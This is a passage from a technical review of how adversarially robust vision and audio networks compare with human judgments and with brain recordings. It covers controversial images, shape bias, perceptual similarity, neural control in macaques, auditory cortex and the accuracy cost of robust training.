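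Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among images that contain object-like forms. They used BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture, and they let the class input blend only the two target classes. In each round, the search drew 22 sets of inputs, scored the resulting pictures and moved its next draw towards the better ones. The quantity to minimise was

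$$-\log p_A(a\mid x)-\log p_B(b\mid x)$$

which approaches zero only when each classifier is nearly certain of its own target. The search does not follow gradients, so a network whose gradients are useless to an attacker gains no advantage.

The four classifiers were two convolutional networks, a ResNet-101 and a ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, a ViT-B and a Swin-L. All four were adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each of the six pairs of classifiers, the researchers used every ordered pair drawn from eight ImageNet classes, such as lion, golden retriever and race car. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two target labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

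On the images designed around its own predictions, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time.

| Classifier | Same label as a participant | Score that also uses confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 0.021 |

The majority vote of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. When all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority vote of the other people matched them about 93% of the time.

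The confidence score in the table runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relation. It was significantly above zero only for the two convolutional networks. They evidently tended to have lower confidence on the images where people disagreed with them, but the effect was weak.

### How far the design explains the near-chance result

Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to check that their design allowed high agreement between classifiers and people. They simulated participants whose average preferences were those of one classifier and who differed from each other as much as the real participants did. That classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers on its own targeted images, so a classifier with human category boundaries would have stood out in the real experiment.

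However, the design fixes the average of the four figures in the table at 50%. The two classifiers in a pair choose opposite labels, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and their percentages add up to 100%. If one classifier had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged 38%.

Scores near 50% show that none of the four classifiers is much closer to people than the others, but not how far all four are from people. Two people compared in the same way, using only images on which they disagree, would also match other people's answers exactly 50% of the time on average, and each would score about 50% if they were equally typical.

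The existence of the images is better evidence about that. The search succeeded for all 336 combinations of classifiers and target classes, usually within eight attempts. People were split almost evenly between the two classifiers in each pair, so each classifier confidently contradicts most people on roughly half of the 504 images designed around it. Individual people may have similar weaknesses, but Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to search for them in the same way.

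### Classifiers that the search did not target

Robust classifiers did better on images designed to divide other networks. Each of the four classifiers matched people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time on images made with the other three. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, leaving out the classifiers used in the search, two smaller versions of these, and three networks built from their weights. The 17 matched people 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%.

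Classifiers probably do better here because the search exploits faults in the two classifiers it targets. A third classifier without those faults responds more to what is visible in the picture. This fits what Feather and colleagues found: when people fail to recognise a network's metamers, other networks often fail too. A test built only on other networks' weaknesses will overstate how closely a classifier's judgements match people's.

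Still, 67.3% is only about halfway from guessing to the noise ceiling of 85.9%. The fairest comparison is with individual people, because a classifier could differ from the majority and still resemble some participants. Pairs of people agreed on 81.3% of their answers, 14 percentage points more than classifiers agreed with people.

Pairs of the 17 classifiers agreed on only 67.2% of the images. If adversarial training led all networks to the same category boundaries, the classifiers should have agreed with each other more than people did, since only people have lapses of attention. The researchers chose images that divide robust classifiers, which lowers this figure. But the convergence seen in representations does not extend to labels on images like these.

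Among the 17 classifiers, agreement with people was not significantly correlated with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or network size. With so few networks, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5 in either direction, so this result rules out only a strong relationship.

All of these classifiers had ℓ∞ adversarial training at a single budget, although ℓ2 training did better in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. Reznik and colleagues also had only one trained copy of each network, so they cannot separate the effects of an architecture from those of its initial weights. Most seriously, they tested no standard networks. Their results show that robust classifiers fall well short of people, but not whether adversarial training moved them closer or further away. Golan and colleagues did compare robust and standard networks in their CIFAR-10 experiments,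 and the robust ones were clearly closer to people.

### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

Two older measures use fixed sets of images instead of a search. One uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the share that match the shape. People mostly go by shape, while standard ImageNet networks mostly go by texture.

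Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory. Five of the networks were ResNet-50s with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Shape bias rose with each increase in the budget, and the most robust of the five had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other networks in the study.

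The same networks became worse at recognising distorted pictures as the budget grew. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy. But the effect depends on the type of distortion. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, a study from the previous year, reports that robust networks do better than standard ones on silhouettes and on pictures repainted in another style. Both alterations remove the original texture, which matters less to a network that relies on shape.

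Error consistency measures whether a network fails on the same pictures as a person. Two observers with high accuracy are both right on most pictures whatever their methods, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e},\qquad e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here *o* is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p₁* and *p₂* are their accuracies. If a person is right on 80% of the pictures and a network on 70%, the agreement expected by chance, *e*, is 0.62. If they are both right or both wrong on 70% of the pictures, κ is 0.08/0.38, or 0.21.

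Geirhos and colleagues found that standard networks, adversarially trained networks and vision transformers made highly similar mistakes on sketches, while people made different ones. The networks whose errors were closest to people's had learned from hundreds of millions of images. Although adversarial training affects shape bias, it evidently does not make a network's mistakes much different from those of other networks.

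The researchers suggest that networks make the same mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training pictures. In support, they found a κ of 0.74 on sketches between a standard ResNet-50 and a standard VGG-16, but only 0.44 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on repainted ImageNet pictures. On the repainted pictures, the values were 0.56 and 0.09. If training data influences errors this much, it is less surprising that they persist when the training objective changes.

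Networks with a stronger shape bias may make errors somewhat more like people's. Among four networks tested on cue-conflict images in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), those with a shape bias of about 21% had a κ with people of 0.07, and the one with a shape bias of 81.4% had a κ of 0.195. However, *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that augmenting a ResNet's training images raised its shape bias but made its errors less like people's.

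*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compared an adversarially trained network with networks whose training imitated the way human vision develops. Despite the gain from adversarial training, the first network's shape bias was lower than that of the developmentally trained networks and well below the human range. It grouped images mainly by the kind of scene, as a standard network did, while the developmentally trained networks grouped them by the shape of the object. The comparison used one trained copy of each network.

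### Robustness and likeness scores across many networks

If robustness and human likeness had a common cause, they should be positively correlated across many kinds of networks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* on 118 networks from Brain-Score, a public library for comparing vision models with brains and behaviour. They took each network's scores on 106 benchmarks and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

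| Average of the benchmarks for | Most variance in robust accuracy explained | Budgets with a significant relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neural recordings | 13% | All three |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 7.1% | Only the smallest |
| Performance on engineering tasks, such as distorted images | 27% | The two smaller ones |

Explaining 13% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of only 0.36. The 13% is an average, though, and only some benchmarks were strongly related to robustness. Many of the behavioural ones were negatively correlated with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets.

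The best predictors of robustness included recordings of how early visual areas respond to textures, and several cue-conflict benchmarks. Hoak and colleagues describe the best predictors as measures of selectivity for texture, but this is misleading for the cue-conflict benchmarks, on which a network scores higher when it chooses the shape. The result is therefore consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' claim that shape bias and robustness are correlated.

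The study compares existing networks, which differ in architecture and training data as well as in robustness. Adversarially trained networks have high robustness and a strong shape bias, so even a few of them among the 118 could produce much of the correlation. The attack budgets are also small, at most a quarter of the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues chose them to spread out the networks' accuracies, since stronger attacks would reduce many to zero. They tested whether more human-like networks are harder to attack, and found that most kinds of likeness predict this poorly.

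### Judging which pictures look alike

Adversarial training helps most clearly in judgments of similarity. In these tests, people see a reference picture and choose which of two others is more like it. A network chooses the picture whose representation has the higher cosine similarity to that of the reference, and would be right half the time by guessing.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They trained the finished networks further on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using two methods, FARE and TeCoA. They then compared each network's choices with people's on two datasets. NIGHTS contains synthetic pictures that differ in ways such as pose, colour and number of objects, and BAPPS contains small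 image patches with various distortions. No network in the table was trained on these judgments.

| Network | NIGHTS, original | NIGHTS, FARE | NIGHTS, TeCoA | BAPPS, original | BAPPS, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
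| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | – | 71.5% | 74.4% |

On unaltered images, every robust network matched people's judgments better than the original version of that network did. Under attack on NIGHTS, the original networks were at most 1.1% accurate, while the robust versions were 65% to 82% accurate. Robustness and clean accuracy improve together on this task, although the same robust networks lose clean accuracy when they classify photographs.

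One might suspect that the extra training on ImageNet caused the improvement, with or without attacks. The FARE loss rules this out for half of the comparison. It keeps the representation φ of an attacked image close to what the original network φ-orig computed for the unaltered one:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

With an attack budget of zero, FARE's loss would be zero before training begins and the network would not change, so the gain with FARE must come from the attacks. TeCoA also uses the ImageNet labels, which could account for part of its larger gains.

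Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features that carry little meaning, and so gives more weight to features that matter to people. Their results after further training on NIGHTS support the idea that adversarial training mainly changes the weighting. The standard CLIP with a ConvNeXt-B then reached 95.4% on NIGHTS, and its robust versions reached 95.3% and 95.0%, so the standard network could evidently learn to use the right features from examples of human judgments. On BAPPS, which was not part of this training, the robust versions still led by more than three points.

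A robust similarity measure can match human judgments less well than a non-robust one. LipSim, an earlier measure with certified robustness, copies the judgments of a non-robust measure called DreamSim. Versions of LipSim agreed with people on 85.1% to 88.5% of NIGHTS, compared with 96.2% for the best version of DreamSim. LipSim uses a different architecture and a different method of achieving robustness, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

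### Why the tasks give different answers

A network can rank pictures by similarity as people do but place the boundaries between categories differently. In the earlier series of pictures from dog (0) to cat (1), the network switches labels at 0.3 and people at 0.6, but both may order the pictures correctly. Both would then rate the picture at 0.4 as more like the one at 0.5 than the one at 0.9, even though the network labels the pictures at 0.4 and 0.5 "cat" and people label them "dog". Similarity tests don't measure where the boundary is, whereas the kind of image search Reznik and colleagues used looks only for that boundary.

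Adversarial training also has little direct influence on boundaries far from photographs. With the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, the largest permitted change to a 224 by 224 pixel picture has an ℓ2 length of about 6, while two photographs are typically 130 apart. The training objective requires a stable label only very close to each photograph, so the boundary can lie almost anywhere in the space between them. The BigGAN pictures lie in that space. People label them consistently, but nothing in a robust classifier's training determined how it should label them.

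People's judgments followed the robust network's when Gaziv and colleagues changed images by far more than the training budget. But their search was for changes that one network responds to strongly, while a search for controversial images looks for those on which two networks disagree. The experiments therefore test different parts of the imperfect match between networks and people.

People may label an image differently after a change within the perturbation budget. Golan and colleagues cite attacks in which a person edits a picture by hand, staying within that budget, until its true class changes. A perfectly robust network would keep the old label and be wrong. The training objective treats every change within the budget as irrelevant to the class, which usually but not always matches human judgment.

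Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images of each class look like, which would give them some guidance on images that fall between photographs. The models that did best in Golan and colleagues' experiments did this. Reznik and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators had a human-like shape bias and made errors similar to people's. Nobody has yet established whether the category boundaries such classifiers draw on ImageNet are closer to those people draw.

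## Evidence from brain recordings and natural video

People's labels and similarity judgments come at the end of visual processing, but brain recordings let researchers compare networks with earlier stages. Robust and standard networks can predict recorded responses to ordinary images or sounds about equally well. Robust networks have a larger advantage when researchers use the networks to design new images or sounds. But neurons also respond to changes that people can't see, so a network can resemble neurons without resembling what people report.

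### Predicting responses and controlling them

Most studies test prediction. Researchers record how a neuron responds to many images, give the same images to a network, and fit a linear map from the activations φ(*x*) of one layer to the neuron's response:

$$\hat r(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x)+b$$

The network and the fitted map together form an encoding model. Its score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to images not used to fit the map. The same method works for functional MRI (fMRI), a brain scan that measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

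A network can predict a neuron's responses well even if it detects a different feature. In the earlier example, where 90 of 100 photographs show either both cat ears and a tail or neither, a network that detects only tails would predict the responses of a neuron that responds only to ears with a correlation of 0.8.

A control experiment would expose the mistake. Researchers change an image's pixels to raise the predicted response, then show the altered image to the animal. With the tail network, these changes would add a tail, and the ear neuron would not respond. In a conference abstract (*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*), Wang (2025) argues that control is the stricter test because accurate prediction may rely only on accidental correlations. But control can also fail when the network has the right features, because the weights *w* are estimated from a limited number of noisy recordings, and the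 pixel changes may exploit errors in those weights.

Results are mixed on whether adversarial training helps networks predict brain activity. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that, in both architectures tested, robust networks predicted responses in monkeys' primary visual cortex better than standard ones. The levels of detail that the robust networks responded to most strongly were also closer to those that the neurons responded to most strongly. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compared many networks and found that robustness to adversarial attacks was the only measure that tracked how well they predicted neural responses to naturalistic images. However, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made fMRI encoding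 models more robust but worse at predicting brain activity.

### The sensitivity of single sites in monkey cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, tested researchers' long-held assumption that neurons in the later stages of vision ignore the tiny changes that fool standard networks. They used two electrode arrays implanted in a monkey to record from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that supports object recognition. Each of the 21 recording sites picked up the combined activity of several neurons.

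For site *i*, let *rᵢ*(*x*) be the response to image *x* and σᵢ the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered images. The normalised sensitivity is

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\right]$$

If a site's responses have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and the worst permitted change shifts them by 20 on average, its sensitivity is 0.5. Dividing by σᵢ makes sites directly comparable with network units, whose activations have arbitrary scales.

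Guo and colleagues could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they attacked a model of the 21 sites. They started with a robust ResNet-50 and added a linear map to predict the sites' responses. Each day they used PGD on the model to find altered images that should change each site's response as much as possible. They showed the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each, then retrained the whole model on the recorded responses. At a perturbation budget of 1, the changes in neural response grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days. These changes were much larger than those produced by random noise or by blending in a picture of another class.

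Measurement noise could make a site look sensitive even if the alterations did not affect it, because the absolute difference between two noisy responses is always positive. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and as negative otherwise, so that pure noise would average out to zero.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the penultimate-layer units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. A better model of the sites could only reveal greater sensitivity in the monkey. The network measurements could also miss the change with the largest effect, but they probably come much closer to it because the attacks had direct access to gradients and used 100 random starts each.

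Adversarial training therefore brings the size of a unit's reactions into the range of IT, and even slightly beyond it, at least for these sites in one monkey. But two systems could be equally sensitive to completely different changes. Guo and colleagues' choice of starting model provides evidence about which changes matter. They compared layers of ResNet-50s trained with different budgets on CKA with IT, on linear prediction, and on how strongly alterations designed for a layer changed IT responses without any fitting. The same layer of the network trained with a budget of 2 scored best on all three tests.

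Guo and colleagues also altered images from the ImageNet category to which a site responded least. An average budget of 4.0 raised the response to the level of the site's preferred category. At a budget of 10, the altered images produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for unaltered images of the preferred categories. Yet the altered images usually didn't look like those categories. An IT site that prefers dogs therefore does not necessarily work as a dog detector, and a network could match its responses without matching the human concept of a dog.

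### Steering a group of neurons

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, a preprint from the same laboratory, describes six experiments on three macaques in which researchers tried to change the activity of one site without disturbing its neighbours, which is harder than changing that site without regard to the others. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 images, typically from ten IT sites. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to alter new images. On the second day, they showed the original and altered images in random order, repeating each about 40 times.

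Let Δ be the change in the responses of *n* sites, and *u* a vector of length 1 that gives the intended direction of change. The intended effect and the side effect are

$$\Delta\cdot u\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lVert\Delta-(\Delta\cdot u)u\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The study first rescales the responses so that one unit, σ, is the standard deviation of responses to natural images. Suppose the goal is to raise the response at one of ten sites. If it rises by 3σ there and by 0.5σ at each of the other sites, the intended effect is 3σ and the side effect is 0.5σ.

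In one experiment, the researchers targeted three of seven sites one at a time, using 50 images. The average increases were 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while the other sites typically changed very little. At the first site, unaltered images produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones averaged 514. At the third site, the altered images averaged 152, which is within the range of 27 to 164 for unaltered images.

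In four more experiments, the researchers targeted combinations of sites. The average intended effect was 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effect on single images. The ratio rose to 4.9 when they averaged the changes over images, because the side effects partly cancelled out. In three of these experiments, they chose eight directions that the model predicted would be easiest to control and only two that it predicted would be hardest, which probably made the average better than it would be for random directions.

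A final experiment imitated natural viewing by showing the monkeys sequences of eight crops from ordinary smartphone photographs, each for about 180 milliseconds. The intended effect was 2.9σ, close to the 3.2σ measured in the usual laboratory conditions.

The model consistently predicted stronger and more precise control than it achieved. Errors in fitting the map could account for much of this gap, so it doesn't have to mean that the network's features differ from the monkey's. When the researchers replaced the monkey with units from the network itself in a simulation, the ratio of intended effects to side effects still fell five-fold short of the prediction.

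These results show that a robust network can guide quite precise changes in neural activity. They don't show that adversarial training is necessary, because the researchers did not try a standard network. The researchers compared their image alterations with ordinary enhancements, such as Photoshop effects, in the model but not in the animals.

### Control with robust and standard networks

The conference abstract *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version of it. It used feature accentuation, which alters a starting image to strengthen the features an encoding model uses. Wang describes the full test as making images that should drive a neuron at several chosen levels, then checking whether its activity follows those levels across its whole range. This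 is more demanding than finding one image with a strong effect, because the model must also predict intermediate responses.

The group expanded the work in a 2026 preprint, which Reznik and colleagues cite as evidence that adversarially trained networks give stronger neural control than non-robust ones. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, another conference abstract, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) conclude from it more generally that strong predictive performance does not ensure control. Equal prediction scores are therefore poor evidence that two networks model IT equally well.

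*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a preprint on human fMRI, illustrates how a model can predict brain responses well and still be unreliable on new images. It uses encoding models built on a CLIP ResNet-50 for regions that respond to faces, places and bodies. Imperceptibly altering an image that should strongly activate a region changed the predicted response dramatically. The preprint concludes that robust models, unlike standard ones, resemble the brain in which directions of image change they are sensitive to.

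### Neural responses and what people report

Robust networks may resemble IT neurons partly because both react to changes that people overlook. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images, one after the other, and asked whether the two were completely identical. When the only difference was an alteration with a budget of 1, designed to change the response of an IT site in the monkey, people were right 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Inattention can't explain this, because they were right 97.4% of the time on occasional trials with two different photographs. Yet alterations of this size measurably changed the responses of IT sites.

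Human and monkey vision seem stable even though the neurons behind them are not, and Guo and colleagues propose two explanations. Perception may be less robust than people think, or later processing may correct errors by combining many neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* adds a related possibility, that many patterns of IT activity correspond to the same percept. The researchers found their alterations nearly invisible, but they didn't measure what the monkeys or any people perceived.

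Likeness to IT neurons can therefore conflict with likeness to people's reports. When a change to an image affects an IT neuron but not what people report seeing, an ideal model of IT should react to it and an ideal model of people's reports should ignore it. The experiments in which people named metamers or changed their answers after large alterations test only likeness to people's reports, and control of IT activity tests only likeness to IT neurons.

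### Sounds that separate two models

Natural recordings can hide differences between models of hearing too. The preprint *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) compared a standard and a robust network as models of the human auditory cortex. An earlier conference abstract, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (2025), describes the method in detail. Both networks had learned to recognise spoken words against background sounds, and the robust one was trained adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 1 on the cochleagram.

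The researchers first fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings from 30 people in two older studies. The two networks predicted responses to natural sounds almost equally well. Their predictions correlated with each other nearly as strongly as possible, given the limited data used to fit them. Because the predictions were so similar, the networks had to score about the same, and the comparison could not show which was better.

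Skrill and colleagues then synthesised sounds for which the predictions would differ. For each voxel *i*, let *Sᵢ* and *Rᵢ* be the responses predicted by the standard and the robust model. The search changed a set of sounds to reduce

$$\sum_i\left(\operatorname{cov}(S_i,R_i)^2+\tfrac12\big[\operatorname{var}(S_i)-V_i\big]^2+\tfrac12\big[\operatorname{var}(R_i)-V_i\big]^2\right)$$

The first term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. The other terms make each model's predictions differ widely between sounds, so that the responses stand out from the scanner's noise. The target variance *Vᵢ* was five times that for natural sounds. The synthesized sounds included speech-like sounds, tones that changed pitch and dense clouds of noise. The method extends controversial stimuli from two labels to every voxel at once. In recordings from 20 people whose data had not guided the synthesis, the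 two models' predictions were less correlated for the new sounds than for natural ones in nearly every voxel.

Finally, the researchers scanned six new people. They fitted both models to natural sounds and tested them on other natural sounds and on the synthesised ones. The models were again nearly tied on natural sounds. On the synthesised sounds, the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the robust model did slightly better than on natural sounds, probably because the responses varied more. The 2026 preprint likewise reports that the robust model predicted responses substantially better in every region tested, an advantage that did not appear at all with natural sounds.

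The design did not force one model to fail. When two sets of predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the measured response can add up to as much as 1, so both models could have reached correlations of 0.7. But as with controversial images, the search may have exploited faults specific to the standard network, so the near-zero score may not hold for unnatural sounds in general. Testing both models on unusual sounds designed without either network would show how far the advantage extends. For vision, the conference abstract *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage for robust models on images outside the usual distribution.

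### Straight paths through natural video

Another test uses video, where each frame is a point in a representation and successive frames trace a path. In pixel values, even a simple movement gives a sharply bent path. In experiments published in 2019, Hénaff and colleagues found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixels, and they suggested that a straight path would make it easier to predict what comes next. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) builds on those experiments.

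If *xₜ* is the representation of frame *t*, the change from the previous frame and the bend between successive changes are

$$v_t=x_t-x_{t-1},\qquad c_t=\arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right)$$

The curvature of a video is the average of these angles, and a straight path has a curvature of zero. For example, if a bright dot moves across three pixels, the frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two changes are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the angle between them is 120°. A representation that recorded only the dot's position would have the values 1, 2 and 3, and its path would be straight.

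Harrington and colleagues measured curvature in many existing networks, using the 12 short greyscale videos from the 2019 experiments, which showed scenes such as rippling water and a person walking through a crowded street. Standard object-recognition networks generally made the paths more curved than they were in pixels. Every adversarially trained network made the paths straighter than its standard counterpart did, and most made them straighter than they were in pixels. Among ResNet-50s, those with ℓ2 training had the straightest paths, though the size of the ℓ2 budget made little difference.

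Networks with other kinds of robustness, such as resistance to image corruptions or small shifts, did not straighten the videos as adversarially trained ones did. VOneNet, whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, is harder to attack than a standard network, but its later layers made the paths much more curved. The effect of adversarial training also depends on the task. In networks that assign a label to every pixel, it reduced curvature only slightly, and the paths stayed more curved than the input. Harrington and colleagues argue that a straight path would not help these networks, since the correct output changes from frame to frame.

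They also found that a robust ResNet-50's probability for the correct label varied less over a video, which they interpret as greater stability. But robust networks tend to give less extreme probabilities, which could reduce the variation even if the predicted label changed just as often.

Straightness concerns only one property of human perception, and it does not concern individual neurons. Simple filter models of early vision, which do not learn to recognise objects, straightened the videos even more than adversarial training did. Blurring can also straighten videos. If the moving dot is blurred to brightness 1, 2, 1 across three pixels, the angle falls from 120° to about 76°. Adversarial training may straighten videos partly by making a network ignore fine detail. Measuring standard networks on blurred videos would help to test this.

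## The measured cost in accuracy

The robust networks that best matched people and neurons make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than standard networks. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3, a common choice in that research, has 13 percentage points lower accuracy on unaltered images than a standard ResNet-50. Smaller budgets, larger networks and better training recipes narrow this gap considerably.

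### How the cost grows with the budget

The fairest way to measure the cost is to train the same architecture with and without adversarial training and take the difference in clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and standard networks, notes that the best entries on public accuracy leaderboards use many different architectures, so comparing robust networks with them does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

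In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four architectures on ImageNet with nine ℓ2 budgets and otherwise identical settings. WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 are versions of ResNet-50 that are two and four times as wide. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each network lost.

| Architecture | Standard accuracy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
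|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 19.7 |
| WRN-50-2 | 77.0% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| WRN-50-4 | 77.9% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 12.7 |

At budgets of 0.05 or less, the loss in accuracy never exceeded 0.7 points, and a few robust networks were slightly more accurate than the standard one. With only one network per cell, differences that small could be due to chance. At a budget of 3, the widest network lost half as much accuracy as ResNet-18, and six other architectures lost between 11 and 21 points.

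Accuracy also falls as the ℓ∞ perturbation limit used in training increases. A ResNet-50 lost 2.1 percentage points at a limit of 0.5/255, 6.7 at 2/255, 11.9 at the usual 4/255 and 21.3 at 8/255.

### Newer architectures and training recipes

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, built a benchmark called ARES and trained newer architectures against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. In the table, clean accuracy is measured on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000, so it is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

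| Architecture | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Cost in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 70.4% | 6.9 | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 | 49.7% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 6.6 | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 6.2 | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | – | 78.7% | – | 62.3% |

On the 1,000-image sample, clean accuracy was 71.0% for the robust ResNet-101 and 79.7% for the robust Swin-L. The benchmark has no matching standard Swin-L. Its only Swin-L without adversarial training reached 86.3% on the full set, but it was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. Some of the 7.6-point difference may come from those extra images.

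The small drop in accuracy for ViT-B is misleading because the standard network is weak. Another ViT-B, pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images, reached 83.6% without adversarial training, about ten points more than the robust ViT-B. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacks act as data augmentation for this architecture, which would narrow the gap between the robust version and a poorly trained standard one. The rows also differ in training as well as architecture. Reznik and colleagues note that the robust ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

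A better training recipe can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues started with plain adversarial training of a small Swin network, then added random image transformations, blends of pairs of images, softened labels and averaging of the weights over training. On the sample, clean accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.6% and robust accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%.

Other choices raise one kind of accuracy and lower the other. On the same sample, Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 67.0% clean and 34.1% robust accuracy, while the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at the same budget had 65.5% and 36.9%.

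Adversarial training lowers accuracy much more on difficult photographs. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 14.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, it fell from 27.1% to 17.7%. But accuracy rose from 53.5% to 59.4% on art and cartoons, and from 40.1% to 45.1% on sketches. These gains fit the stronger shape bias of robust networks, though that bias evidently doesn't help them recognise objects from unusual angles.

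### The leading networks on CIFAR-10

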